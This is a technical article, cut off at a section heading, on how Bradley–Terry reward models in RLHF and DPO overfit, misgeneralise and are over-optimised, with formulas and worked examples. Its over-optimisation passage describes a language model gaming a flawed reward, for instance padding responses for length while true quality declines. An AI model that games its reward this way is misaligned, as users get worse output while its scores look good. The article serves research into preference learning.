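# Overfitting and misgeneralisation of Bradley–Terry reward models

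## How the Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into rewards

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a number and uses the difference between two items' numbers to predict how often people will choose one over the other. Statisticians have applied it to chess tournaments and wine tastings. Since the late 2010s, AI developers have used it to turn human judgements about text into a score, called the reward, and have then trained language models to produce text that scores highly. A reward fitted this way can match the comparisons it was fitted to and still rank other responses differently from how people would. It is harder to say how much of this comes from the Bradley–Terry model itself, how much from the data, and how much from training the language model too hard against the reward.

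### Preference data and RLHF

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response was preferred. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they score outputs one at a time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert-written answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes many datasets in which a language model chooses the preferred response, largely because human annotators are expensive.

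The standard way to use comparison data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the template, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to some 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. In the last stage, the language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. From each score, they subtracted a penalty for diverging from the starting model, known as the reference model.

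The people who label these data often disagree. The contractors who supplied the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6 per cent accuracy.

### The formula and its loss

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

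P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. For a recorded pair, with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) is the margin.

Nobody observes r directly. Developers estimate it by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice they minimise the negative log-likelihood:

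L(r) = − average over recorded pairs of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the logistic regression loss applied to reward differences. Ordinary logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by passing a weighted sum of features through σ. A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, so the reward is a weighted sum w · h(x, y) of features h that the network computes from the text. The margin is w · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)). If the features stay fixed, fitting w is a logistic regression in which each data point is the difference between two feature vectors. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this form of the model back to 1973. Training a reward model normally changes the features too, which makes the regression nonlinear but doesn't change the loss.

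Suppose a reward model gives response A a reward of 2.386 and response B a reward of 1. A's margin over B is 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4, so the model predicts odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance, that a person prefers A. The loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, if the person chooses A and −log 0.2, or 1.61, if the person chooses B. If 80 per cent of people choose A, the average loss is 0.50, and any other margin would give a higher average.

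Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the margin at 1.386, the prediction at 80 per cent and the loss unchanged. Comparisons therefore fix rewards only up to a constant. Because each comparison stays within one prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant by shifting all rewards so that the human-written answers averaged zero. Doubling both rewards in the example, however, doubles the margin to 2.772 and raises the prediction to 94 per cent.

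### From tournaments to text

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and the model was named after them. In this classical use, the statistician estimates one strength parameter for each player from that player's many games. Chatbot leaderboards still work this way. Sun and colleagues cite one that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

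In reward modelling, the "players" are prompt–response pairs, and most are compared only once. A dataset of N prompt–response pairs therefore typically has N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate strengths from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N. (InstructGPT's rankings were somewhat richer, comparing each response with three to eight others.) Developers get round this shortage by training one network for all prompts, which computes the reward from the text, instead of estimating each strength separately. The network can therefore also score responses that no one has compared. Sun and colleagues proved that such a network will predict preference probabilities accurately given enough comparisons, provided the true reward is a smooth enough function of the features and training gets close to the best fit.

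When the items are texts, the Bradley–Terry assumption amounts to saying that each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and the annotator picks whichever response then looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A Gaussian distribution gives the closely related Thurstone model. One label per pair gives little chance to check these assumptions, because a single choice cannot distinguish a pair on which people split 60 to 40 from one on which they all agree. The network's prediction for such a pair depends on what it has learned from other pairs.

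### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is complicated to run and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues proposed a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs with no separate reward model. The derivation starts from the quantity that RLHF maximises:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the language model in training, π₀ is the reference model, KL measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward function r, the best possible π has a known form:

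π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probabilities and tilt them towards high reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is expensive to estimate because it runs over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. It shifts both rewards equally, like the 100 in the example above, and so it drops out of the margin. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry loss:

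L(π) = − average of log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) is the implicit reward of a response. DPO is thus a Bradley–Terry fit in which the language model also serves as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, for every Bradley–Terry reward function, some language model has an implicit reward equal to it up to a constant for each prompt. A difficulty that follows from the loss or the data alone should therefore appear both in DPO and in separate reward models.

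Other difficulties need not carry over, because an implicit reward can change only if the language model's probabilities for text change. For the implicit margin to reach 1.386 when β = 0.1, training must multiply the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by 4¹⁰, about a million, relative to the reference model. A separate reward model reaches the same margin by changing two scores, without making any text more or less likely. The free constant also matters more in DPO. If the implicit rewards of both responses fall by the same amount, the loss does not change, but the language model becomes less likely to write either one.

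The two kinds of reward also generalise differently, even with the same data, loss and starting model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) tested models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found the two about equally accurate on held-out data from the training source. On data from other sources, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained both kinds on a general chat dataset and found the separate reward models more accurate on held-out chat, at 75.2 per cent against 64.6, but less accurate on mathematics and code, at 62.1 against 72.0. The paper attributes the implicit reward's deficit on chat to how each reward is computed. A separate reward model computes it from an internal representation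 of the whole response, which tends to encode meaning, whereas the implicit reward depends more heavily on the particular words. So a failure observed under DPO could be more or less severe than in a separate reward model, depending on how the new responses differ from those in the training data.

### Four kinds of failure

*Overfitting* means fitting chance features of a finite dataset, which makes predictions on new comparisons worse. Ouyang and colleagues encountered this problem early. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. Processing all of a prompt's comparisons together fixed this and considerably improved accuracy on validation data.

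A Bradley–Terry model is *misspecified* when no reward function can reproduce the true preference probabilities. Neither more data nor a different training procedure fixes this. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as the standard example. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by 80 to 20 each time. The model would need a reward difference of 1.386 for each pair, but the three differences around the cycle must add up to zero. With equal data on each pair, the best fit gives all three options the same reward and predicts 50 per cent for every comparison. RLHF and DPO both rely on the assumption that fails here, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) points out.

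*Misgeneralisation* means wrong rankings on prompts or responses unlike those in the training data. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on prompts that asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. Four handwritten responses expressing agreement were always preferred to four expressing disagreement. Both separate and implicit reward models learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the separate models remained perfect, but the implicit ones were right about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. Neither label noise nor misspecification can explain the result, because the labels were all correct and a correct reward function existed.

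*Over-optimisation* is a fall in true quality while the learned reward keeps rising, and it happens only when somebody trains a model against that reward. For example, a mostly sound reward model might add a little reward for length. This does little harm when the reward model is choosing between two ordinary answers, but a long PPO run against it will tend to produce padding, since padding is an easy way to gain reward. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sketch the usual curve, in which the learned reward climbs steadily as the language model moves away from the reference model, while the true reward peaks and then declines. Ouyang and colleagues included their penalty for moving away from the reference model to limit this. Over-optimisation always depends on some other error in the learned reward, because a perfect reward could not be over-optimised.

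Four papers from 2024 drew attention to several of these problems. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that DPO hurt their model's performance on reasoning tasks, while two alternative methods improved it. They also trained a separate reward model with an extra term in its loss. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) reported that DPO can make the preferred response less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes even less likely. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO allows every solution PPO can reach, plus others, including some that favour responses absent from the preference data. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) treated training as a two-player game over preference probabilities and proved that, under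 an idealised assumption, the average of the successive models approaches the game's equilibrium. Most of this evidence concerns language models trained on preferences. It applies to separate reward models only where the loss or the data cause the problem.

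## Theory: why a finite set of comparisons pushes rewards without limit

One overfitting problem comes from the Bradley–Terry loss itself, so it affects both separate reward models and DPO. If every label for a pair of responses favours the same response, the loss keeps falling as the reward margin between the two grows, and never reaches a minimum.

### A single label has no best margin

For a pair with one label, the loss at margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)), which is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.313 at 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. The loss falls more and more slowly as the margin grows, but it never reaches a minimum. The maximum likelihood estimate of the margin is therefore infinite, which means that one person's choice leads to a predicted probability of 1 that anyone else would choose the same way.

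Suppose that 80 per cent of people prefer response A to response B, so that the correct margin is 1.386. If three people are asked independently, the chance that they all agree is 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52 per cent, and the estimate is then infinite. This includes a 0.8 per cent chance that it is infinite in the wrong direction. If they split two to one, the estimate is 0.693 or −0.693, so no outcome gives 1.386. Ten people would still be unanimous 11 per cent of the time, and twenty people about 1 per cent of the time. With only one label per comparison, as is usual, the estimate is always infinite.

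An inflated margin in the right direction doesn't change the ranking, since A still scores above B, but it makes the predicted probabilities too extreme. On a pair where people split 80 to 20, a margin of 10 gives an average loss of 2.00 on fresh labels, against 0.50 at the right margin and 0.69 for a model that predicts 50 per cent every time. In the next stage of RLHF, an inflated reward can also outweigh the KL penalty.

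In a real reward model, the margins can't move independently because one network computes them all. Suppose the features are fixed and only the final layer's weights w can change. If some w puts every training pair in the right order, doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss. This is true however large w already is, so no finite w minimises the loss. Such a w always exists when the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons. A large network that adjusts its features during training can often fit many more comparisons than it has features. But when two annotators disagree about the same pair, no reward function can satisfy both, and that pair's margin has a finite best value.

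In practice, the margin stays finite, and its growth slows sharply as training continues. For a single free margin that starts at zero, gradient descent with small steps takes about 145 times as long to reach 10 as to reach 5. A reward model's final margin therefore depends partly on when its developers stop training.

### DPO and certain preferences

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out what an infinite margin does to a language model. The best language model for a given reward satisfies

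π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) = (π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) · exp(margin / β)

With a margin of 5, a weak penalty of β = 0.1 lets the odds of the preferred response grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. Raising β to 1 cuts the factor to e⁵, or 148. The penalty therefore works as intended while the margin is finite. If the margin is infinite, dividing it by any β leaves it infinite, and the probability of the rejected response is zero however strong the penalty. This can happen even when the true preference is not certain because, as Azar and colleagues point out, a true preference of 80 per cent can easily look like 100 per cent in a handful of labels.

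They attribute the problem to the scale on which RLHF and DPO measure success. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, both methods maximise the average log-odds that people prefer the language model's response to an alternative, minus the penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a preference from 99 per cent to 99.75 per cent increases them as much as raising one from 50 per cent to 80.

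RLHF with a separate reward model seems to suffer less from this problem. Azar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being "underfit" in practice. The rewards that best fit the comparisons would be infinite, but training stops short of them, and developers also regularise the reward function. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the penalty still constrains the policy in the second stage. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

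This remark describes how people train reward models, and Azar and colleagues support it by citing earlier practice. It gives no guarantee, because the loss is the same in both cases. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, note that a separate reward model also needs an infinite margin to match a label of 1. Early stopping can restrain DPO too, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. The two-stage method does have the advantage of fixing the rewards before the language model is trained on them, so a developer can try several values of β against the same finite rewards. In DPO, a single run widens the margin and changes the language model at the same time.

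Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They replace the log-odds with the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Up to a constant factor, the resulting loss is

L(π) = average of (m − ½)²

where m is the implicit margin, as in DPO. The target of ½ comes from counting each comparison in both orders. The preferred response has a target of 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and the margin that best fits both lies halfway between.

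Under IPO, a unanimous pair has a best margin of 0.5. The odds of the preferred response grow by a factor of 148 with β = 0.1 and by a factor of 1.65 with β = 1, so the strength of the penalty affects the result again. For a single pair on which people split 80 to 20, the best margin is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If only three labels were collected and all favoured the majority's choice, IPO would still set the margin too high, but only by 0.2.

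Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small problems with a few options and no text. It did badly in at least one comparison on a language model. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and scored it on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades chat answers out of 10. The model scored 6.84 before preference training, 7.40 after DPO and 6.50 after IPO. One score for one model is weak evidence against IPO, but it shows that a finite target is not enough to make a good language model.

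### Softer labels

Label smoothing also gives the margin a finite target, and it keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. Instead of treating the recorded choice as certain, the developer assumes a small probability ε that the opposite label is right. The loss for one pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The second term grows with the margin, so the sum has a minimum at m = log((1 − ε) / ε). With 10 per cent smoothing, the best margin is log 9, or 2.197, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 90 per cent. On the pair that divides people 80 to 20, that margin gives an average loss of 0.54 on fresh labels, close to the best possible 0.50.

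The drawback of smoothing is that it gives every singly labelled pair the same target margin, 2.197. This is too large for a pair on which people split 80 to 20, and too small for one on which 99 per cent agree, where the right margin is 4.595. Smoothing also biases the fit permanently. Even with unlimited labels on the 80–20 pair, the fit would settle on 74 per cent instead of 80.

Kim and colleagues set a separate target for each pair instead of a single target for all pairs. They multiply the difference between the two responses' ratings by a constant and pass the result through σ, so two responses with almost equal ratings get a target near 50 per cent. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.53 on MT-bench, slightly above DPO's 7.40. The gap was wider on a dataset of Reddit replies, where net votes served as ratings. The model scored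 7.23 there against 6.49 for DPO, which had made the model worse than it was before preference training. However, the method needs ratings, which a plain record of preferences does not contain.

### One unlucky comparison

A reward model can have plenty of data overall and still get an infinite estimate from a single label. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare A with B a thousand times and A with C once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator picks A over C with probability 0.73, and A's estimated margin over C is then plus infinity. With probability 0.27 the annotator picks C, and the estimate is minus infinity. In that case, a language model trained hard on the resulting rewards would always produce C, whose true reward is 0, so the same unlucky label causes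 both overfitting and over-optimisation.

More data solves this problem only if it includes enough of the rare comparisons. Zhu and colleagues restate the classical result that the estimates converge to the true rewards when each pair keeps a fixed share of a growing dataset. They then let the rare pair's share shrink as the dataset grows. For any dataset size n above 500, they construct a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's loss on new data exceeds the true model's by an arbitrarily large amount. Here each comparison has a 1/n chance of being the rare pair, so the dataset contains that pair exactly once about 37 per cent of the time. Its label is wrong in 27 per cent of those cases, so the pair appears once with the wrong label about 10 per cent of the time.

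In language data, any given pair of responses is usually compared only a few times. A reward model can still generalise because different comparisons share features. A feature that appears in thousands of pairs gets a reliable weight, but the weight of a feature that appears in only one pair can fit whatever the annotator happened to choose.

The example also explains why developers commonly train reward models for only one pass. Zhu and colleagues calculated the rewards after a single gradient step from equal starting values. Each response's reward is then proportional to the number of times annotators preferred it minus the number of times they rejected it. Over the thousand comparisons between A and B, this difference averages about 462 for A and −462 for B, while C's single comparison gives it 1 or −1, so that one label can no longer put C above A. However, the rewards now partly reflect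 how often each response appeared. B and C are equally good, but B ends up far below C because annotators compared it with A more often.

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to keep this protection while training for longer. After each pass through the data, the algorithm replaces every label with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. For a pair with many comparisons, the rewards fit the observed frequencies closely before the labels change much. For a rarely compared pair, the label drifts towards 50 per cent before the rewards move far, so the margin stays near zero.

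This works only if the rewards and labels change at suitably different speeds and training stops in time. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a pair with mixed labels has only one equilibrium, where the margin is zero and the label is 50 per cent. If the procedure ran forever, it would erase what the model had learned about such a pair.

In their experiments, a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters generated labels using the Bradley–Terry formula. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. Standard training began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, whereas with iterative data smoothing the test loss kept falling until training converged. PPO over-optimised the standard reward models within a few thousand steps, but the gold reward kept rising when PPO used the models trained with smoothing.

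The labels followed the Bradley–Terry model by construction, so misspecification cannot explain this overfitting. Finite data and long training were enough to produce it. At the start of the paper, Zhu and colleagues call the loss's poor handling of unevenly covered data the root cause of both problems. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that bias in human preference data may also contribute. The experiment better supports the cautious claim, because it included no human bias and so could not test its effect.

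### Responses that no comparison connects

Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, all for the same prompt, and never compare across the two pairs. Adding 100 to the rewards of both C and D changes neither margin, so the loss cannot determine whether A is better than C. The best fit is therefore not unique, whatever the labels are. More labels on the same two pairs would fix the margins but leave the gap between the pairs undetermined, so this problem is different from that of the infinite margin.

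*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO is always in this position, because a prompt has endless possible responses and a dataset contains only a few. The paper proves that if even one response never appears in the comparisons, any solution to the DPO problem has others that fit equally well.

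For example, a reference model might give responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, while the data compare only A and B. With β = 1 and A preferred 80 per cent of the time, the best DPO fit multiplies the odds of A against B by 4, from 1.5 to 6. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 achieve this, but so do 0.06, 0.01 and 0.93, which make the language model almost always produce C, the response nobody has judged. If C is really as good as B, the RLHF solution is 0.63, 0.11 and 0.26, but the DPO loss is the same for any probabilities that make A six times as likely as B.

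Hong and colleagues found signs of this in practice. After DPO training, responses written for other prompts, which hardly anyone would prefer, had implicit rewards not much lower than those of the ordinary rejected responses.

Their alternative is an energy-based model, which gives the probability that people prefer a response to every other possible response:

p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (sum of exp(r(x, y′)) over all responses y′)

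Since every response appears in the sum, the true probabilities determine all the rewards up to one constant per prompt. The proof assumes that there are only finitely many responses people could ever prefer, and that all others have a reward of minus infinity. Nobody can compute the full sum, so the training loss compares each preferred response with its rejected partner and with a few responses to other prompts. Without the responses to other prompts, the loss is the same as DPO's.

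The uniqueness theorem applies to the true preference distribution, and it does not stop the reward margin from growing without limit on a finite set of comparisons. With one preferred response per prompt, the new loss still falls as that response's reward rises above all the others. The training curves in the December 2024 version of the paper are consistent with this. DPO's scores fell quickly after the first pass through the data, while the energy-based method peaked at the end of the second pass and then overfit more slowly.

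On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, the energy-based method did modestly better than DPO, winning 19.2 per cent of the time against 17.4 per cent after a correction for length. Adding a constant to the rejected response's reward inside the DPO loss raised DPO to 22.3 per cent. That change makes the loss favour wider margins, so it is hard to argue from these scores that wide margins were DPO's main weakness. IPO scored 13.0 per cent, but with β at 0.01 its target allows the odds to grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, so its score is little evidence of how a tight limit would perform.

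The non-uniqueness matters less for separate reward models. In a summary for lay readers, Hong and colleagues write that the Bradley–Terry model performs adequately for these models, and they criticise DPO's implicit rewards instead. Shared features link responses that nobody has compared, but the accuracy of those links depends on the features.

### Small errors in strong preferences

Even when comparisons connect all the responses, large margins make the indirect conclusions fragile. Let A, B and C be three responses, with data on A against C and on C against B but none on A against B. Under the Bradley–Terry model the margins add up, so the odds multiply:

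odds(A over B) = odds(A over C) × odds(C over B)

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how this affects small errors. In their example, people prefer A to C 99 per cent of the time and C to B only 2 per cent of the time. Two training runs learn the 2 per cent correctly, but one overestimates the 99 per cent by about one percentage point and the other underestimates it by about the same amount.

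| Learned P(A over C) | Learned P(C over B) | Odds of A over C | Inferred P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.02 | 49 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 (true value) | 0.02 | 99 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.995 |

The reward model from one run scores A only 0.005 above B, so it predicts that each is about equally likely to be preferred. The model from the other run scores A 5.3 above B, which by the paper's formula gives A a 0.995 probability of being preferred (the paper prints 0.96).

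The difference barely changes the training loss. When the label says that A is better than C, the loss is 0.020 for a prediction of 0.9801 and 0.0001 for a prediction of 0.9999. Annotators could not easily settle which prediction is right either, because they would have to distinguish two dissenters in a hundred from one in ten thousand, and one label per pair is far too few for that.

Xu and Kankanhalli also calculated how common such sensitivity is. If the two known probabilities were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, their formula implies that a small change in P(A over C) would change P(A over B) by more than twice as much in about 7 per cent of cases, and by more than ten times as much in only 0.3 per cent. However, unanimous labels push predictions towards 0 and 1, where the sensitive cases lie, so long training makes these cases more common than an even spread would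 suggest.

Replacing the logistic curve with another one would not solve this. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the amplification can be arbitrarily large in any model that computes preferences from reward differences through a smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric curve running from 0 to 1. This includes the Thurstone model, which uses the cumulative Gaussian curve.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

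Against all this stands the convergence theorem of Sun and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks at least as fast as

log²(n) · n^(−a), where a = (1 + α)s / ((1 + α)s + d)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a prompt and response. The constant s measures how smooth the true preference probabilities are, and α measures another kind of regularity.

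The theorem assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the embedding is known and fixed. The network must also satisfy regularity conditions and come close to the lowest possible training loss, within a tolerance that tightens as n grows. The theorem's measure of error is capped. Without a cap, a single wrong prediction made with complete certainty would make the error infinite, as happens in Zhu and colleagues' three-response example. The two results are compatible because the cap stops a rare, extreme error from dominating the average.

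The rate is slow when d is large. If (1 + α)s is 2 and d is 100, then a is about 0.02, and halving n^(−a) takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many comparisons. Real embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so reward models may well learn much faster, but the formula cannot explain why they work with the datasets developers actually have.

Sun and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error in reward differences, which becomes looser as preferences get stronger. The bound contains a factor of 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p lies between the true and predicted preference probabilities. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5, about 100 when p is 0.99 and about 10,000 when p is 0.9999. They conclude that annotators should compare responses of similar quality.

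Some uses of a reward model only require it to rank responses correctly. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose the same response even if all the margins are ten times too large. But in PPO with a fixed penalty, margins ten times too large have the same effect as a penalty ten times too weak.

For DPO, Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived a guarantee that covers IPO as well. They limit the number of training steps, so that the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value and the margins have no time to run away. In their setting, each prompt belongs to one of two clusters, the correct response is a single token that depends on the cluster, and random errors flip a fraction ε of the labels. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, the share of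 new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. With d = 4,096, the exponent is −273 when γ is 1 and only −3.9 when γ is 0.1. With enough data, the guarantee holds even when ε is close to one half.

Im and Li checked the clustering assumption on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a set of short statements about personality and beliefs. Within each cluster, the embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the cluster's mean. But these statements call for one of two fixed answers, which makes them very different from open-ended chat. The theorem also covers only new prompts from the same two clusters, so it does not rule out misgeneralisation.

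Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, allow much more general prompts and responses, but they clip every implicit reward to lie between −B and B. Their limit on the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond the lowest that any predictor could achieve, has four parts. One covers the network's inability to represent the best rewards, and another covers preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The remaining two come from having finite data. One of them grows with the flexibility of the network, and the other is

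2 log(1 + exp(2B)) · √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Take 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05. With B = 5, this part alone is 0.086. With B = 50 it is 0.86, more than the entire loss of a model that always predicts 50 per cent. Without clipping there would be no guarantee at all.

Wills and colleagues show that pairwise ranking accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. Even at the tighter value of 0.086, this bound allows a shortfall of up to 41 percentage points. The result also requires every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Preferences with probability 0 or 1, for which the best margin is infinite, are left to future work.

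## Theory: what the fit recovers when preferences do not follow the model

With enough labels on every pair, the fitted reward margins are no longer infinite. But if preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fit still converges to wrong probabilities, and these depend on which pairs annotators compared.

### When a reward function exists

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and ask when a reward function could have produced them. They treat a preference dataset as a sample from a distribution P(x, y⁺, y⁻) over prompts, preferred responses and rejected responses. Their basic quantity is the conditional preference distribution, the probability that y wins in a record that compares y with y′:

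ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

In a large dataset, this is the share of the comparisons between y and y′ that y won. A reward function can reproduce these shares exactly if and only if there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair in the data. The left side is the odds that y beats y′, and the reward is log h.

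A cycle like rock–paper–scissors fails this test. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time, then h(A)/h(B), h(B)/h(C) and h(C)/h(A) would each have to equal 7/3, but their product is always 1.

Preferences can also fail the test without forming a cycle. If people prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, then under the model they must prefer A to C 84.5 per cent of the time. If they prefer A to C only 75 per cent of the time, their ranking of the three responses is still consistent, but no reward function can reproduce all three rates.

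Pukdee and colleagues also connect the test to how a dataset is made. Suppose a developer draws each preferred response from one source, with probabilities p₊, and independently draws each rejected response from another, with probabilities p₋. The preferences then always follow the Bradley–Terry model, with reward log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)). A developer can do this by having a good language model write the preferred responses and a bad one write the rejected responses. However, the reward then measures only how much more likely the good model is than the bad one to produce a response. If the good model also writes longer answers, the correct reward for that dataset favours length.

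Conversely, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, some independent pair of sources would produce the same preferences, but the actual data need not have come from such a pair. If a person picks the better of two responses from the same language model, the winner and the loser depend on each other, even when the person's choices follow the formula exactly. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for example when the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one, but dependence alone can't prove that the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified.

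### The closest fit

Training produces rewards whether or not the preferences pass the test. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss equals

constant + Z · average over compared pairs of KL(ω ‖ σ(margin))

where Z is a positive constant and the KL term is the extra loss from predicting σ(margin) when the true share is ω. The average counts each pair as often as the data compare it. Training therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry distribution to the true preferences, but "closest" depends on the choice of comparisons, and a pair that nobody compares has no influence at all.

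In the 70 per cent cycle, this makes a large difference:

| Pair | True preference | Fit with all pairs compared equally | Fit with A–C compared a tenth as often as each other pair | Fit with A–C never compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| A over C | 30% | 50% | 78% | 84.5% |

If annotators never compare A with C, the fit matches the other two pairs perfectly and adds their margins to predict that A beats C 84.5 per cent of the time. The true rate is 30 per cent. A developer who tested this model on new comparisons from the same source would find nothing wrong, because its average loss there is 0.61, the lowest any predictor could achieve. On comparisons between A and C, its average loss would be 1.35, about twice that of a model that always predicts 50 per cent.

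Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with 16 items and a small neural network. They built one dataset that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another that did not but had the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards came close to the same target on both datasets. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset and from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. Part of the second error would remain with any amount of data.

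### Pooling people with different tastes

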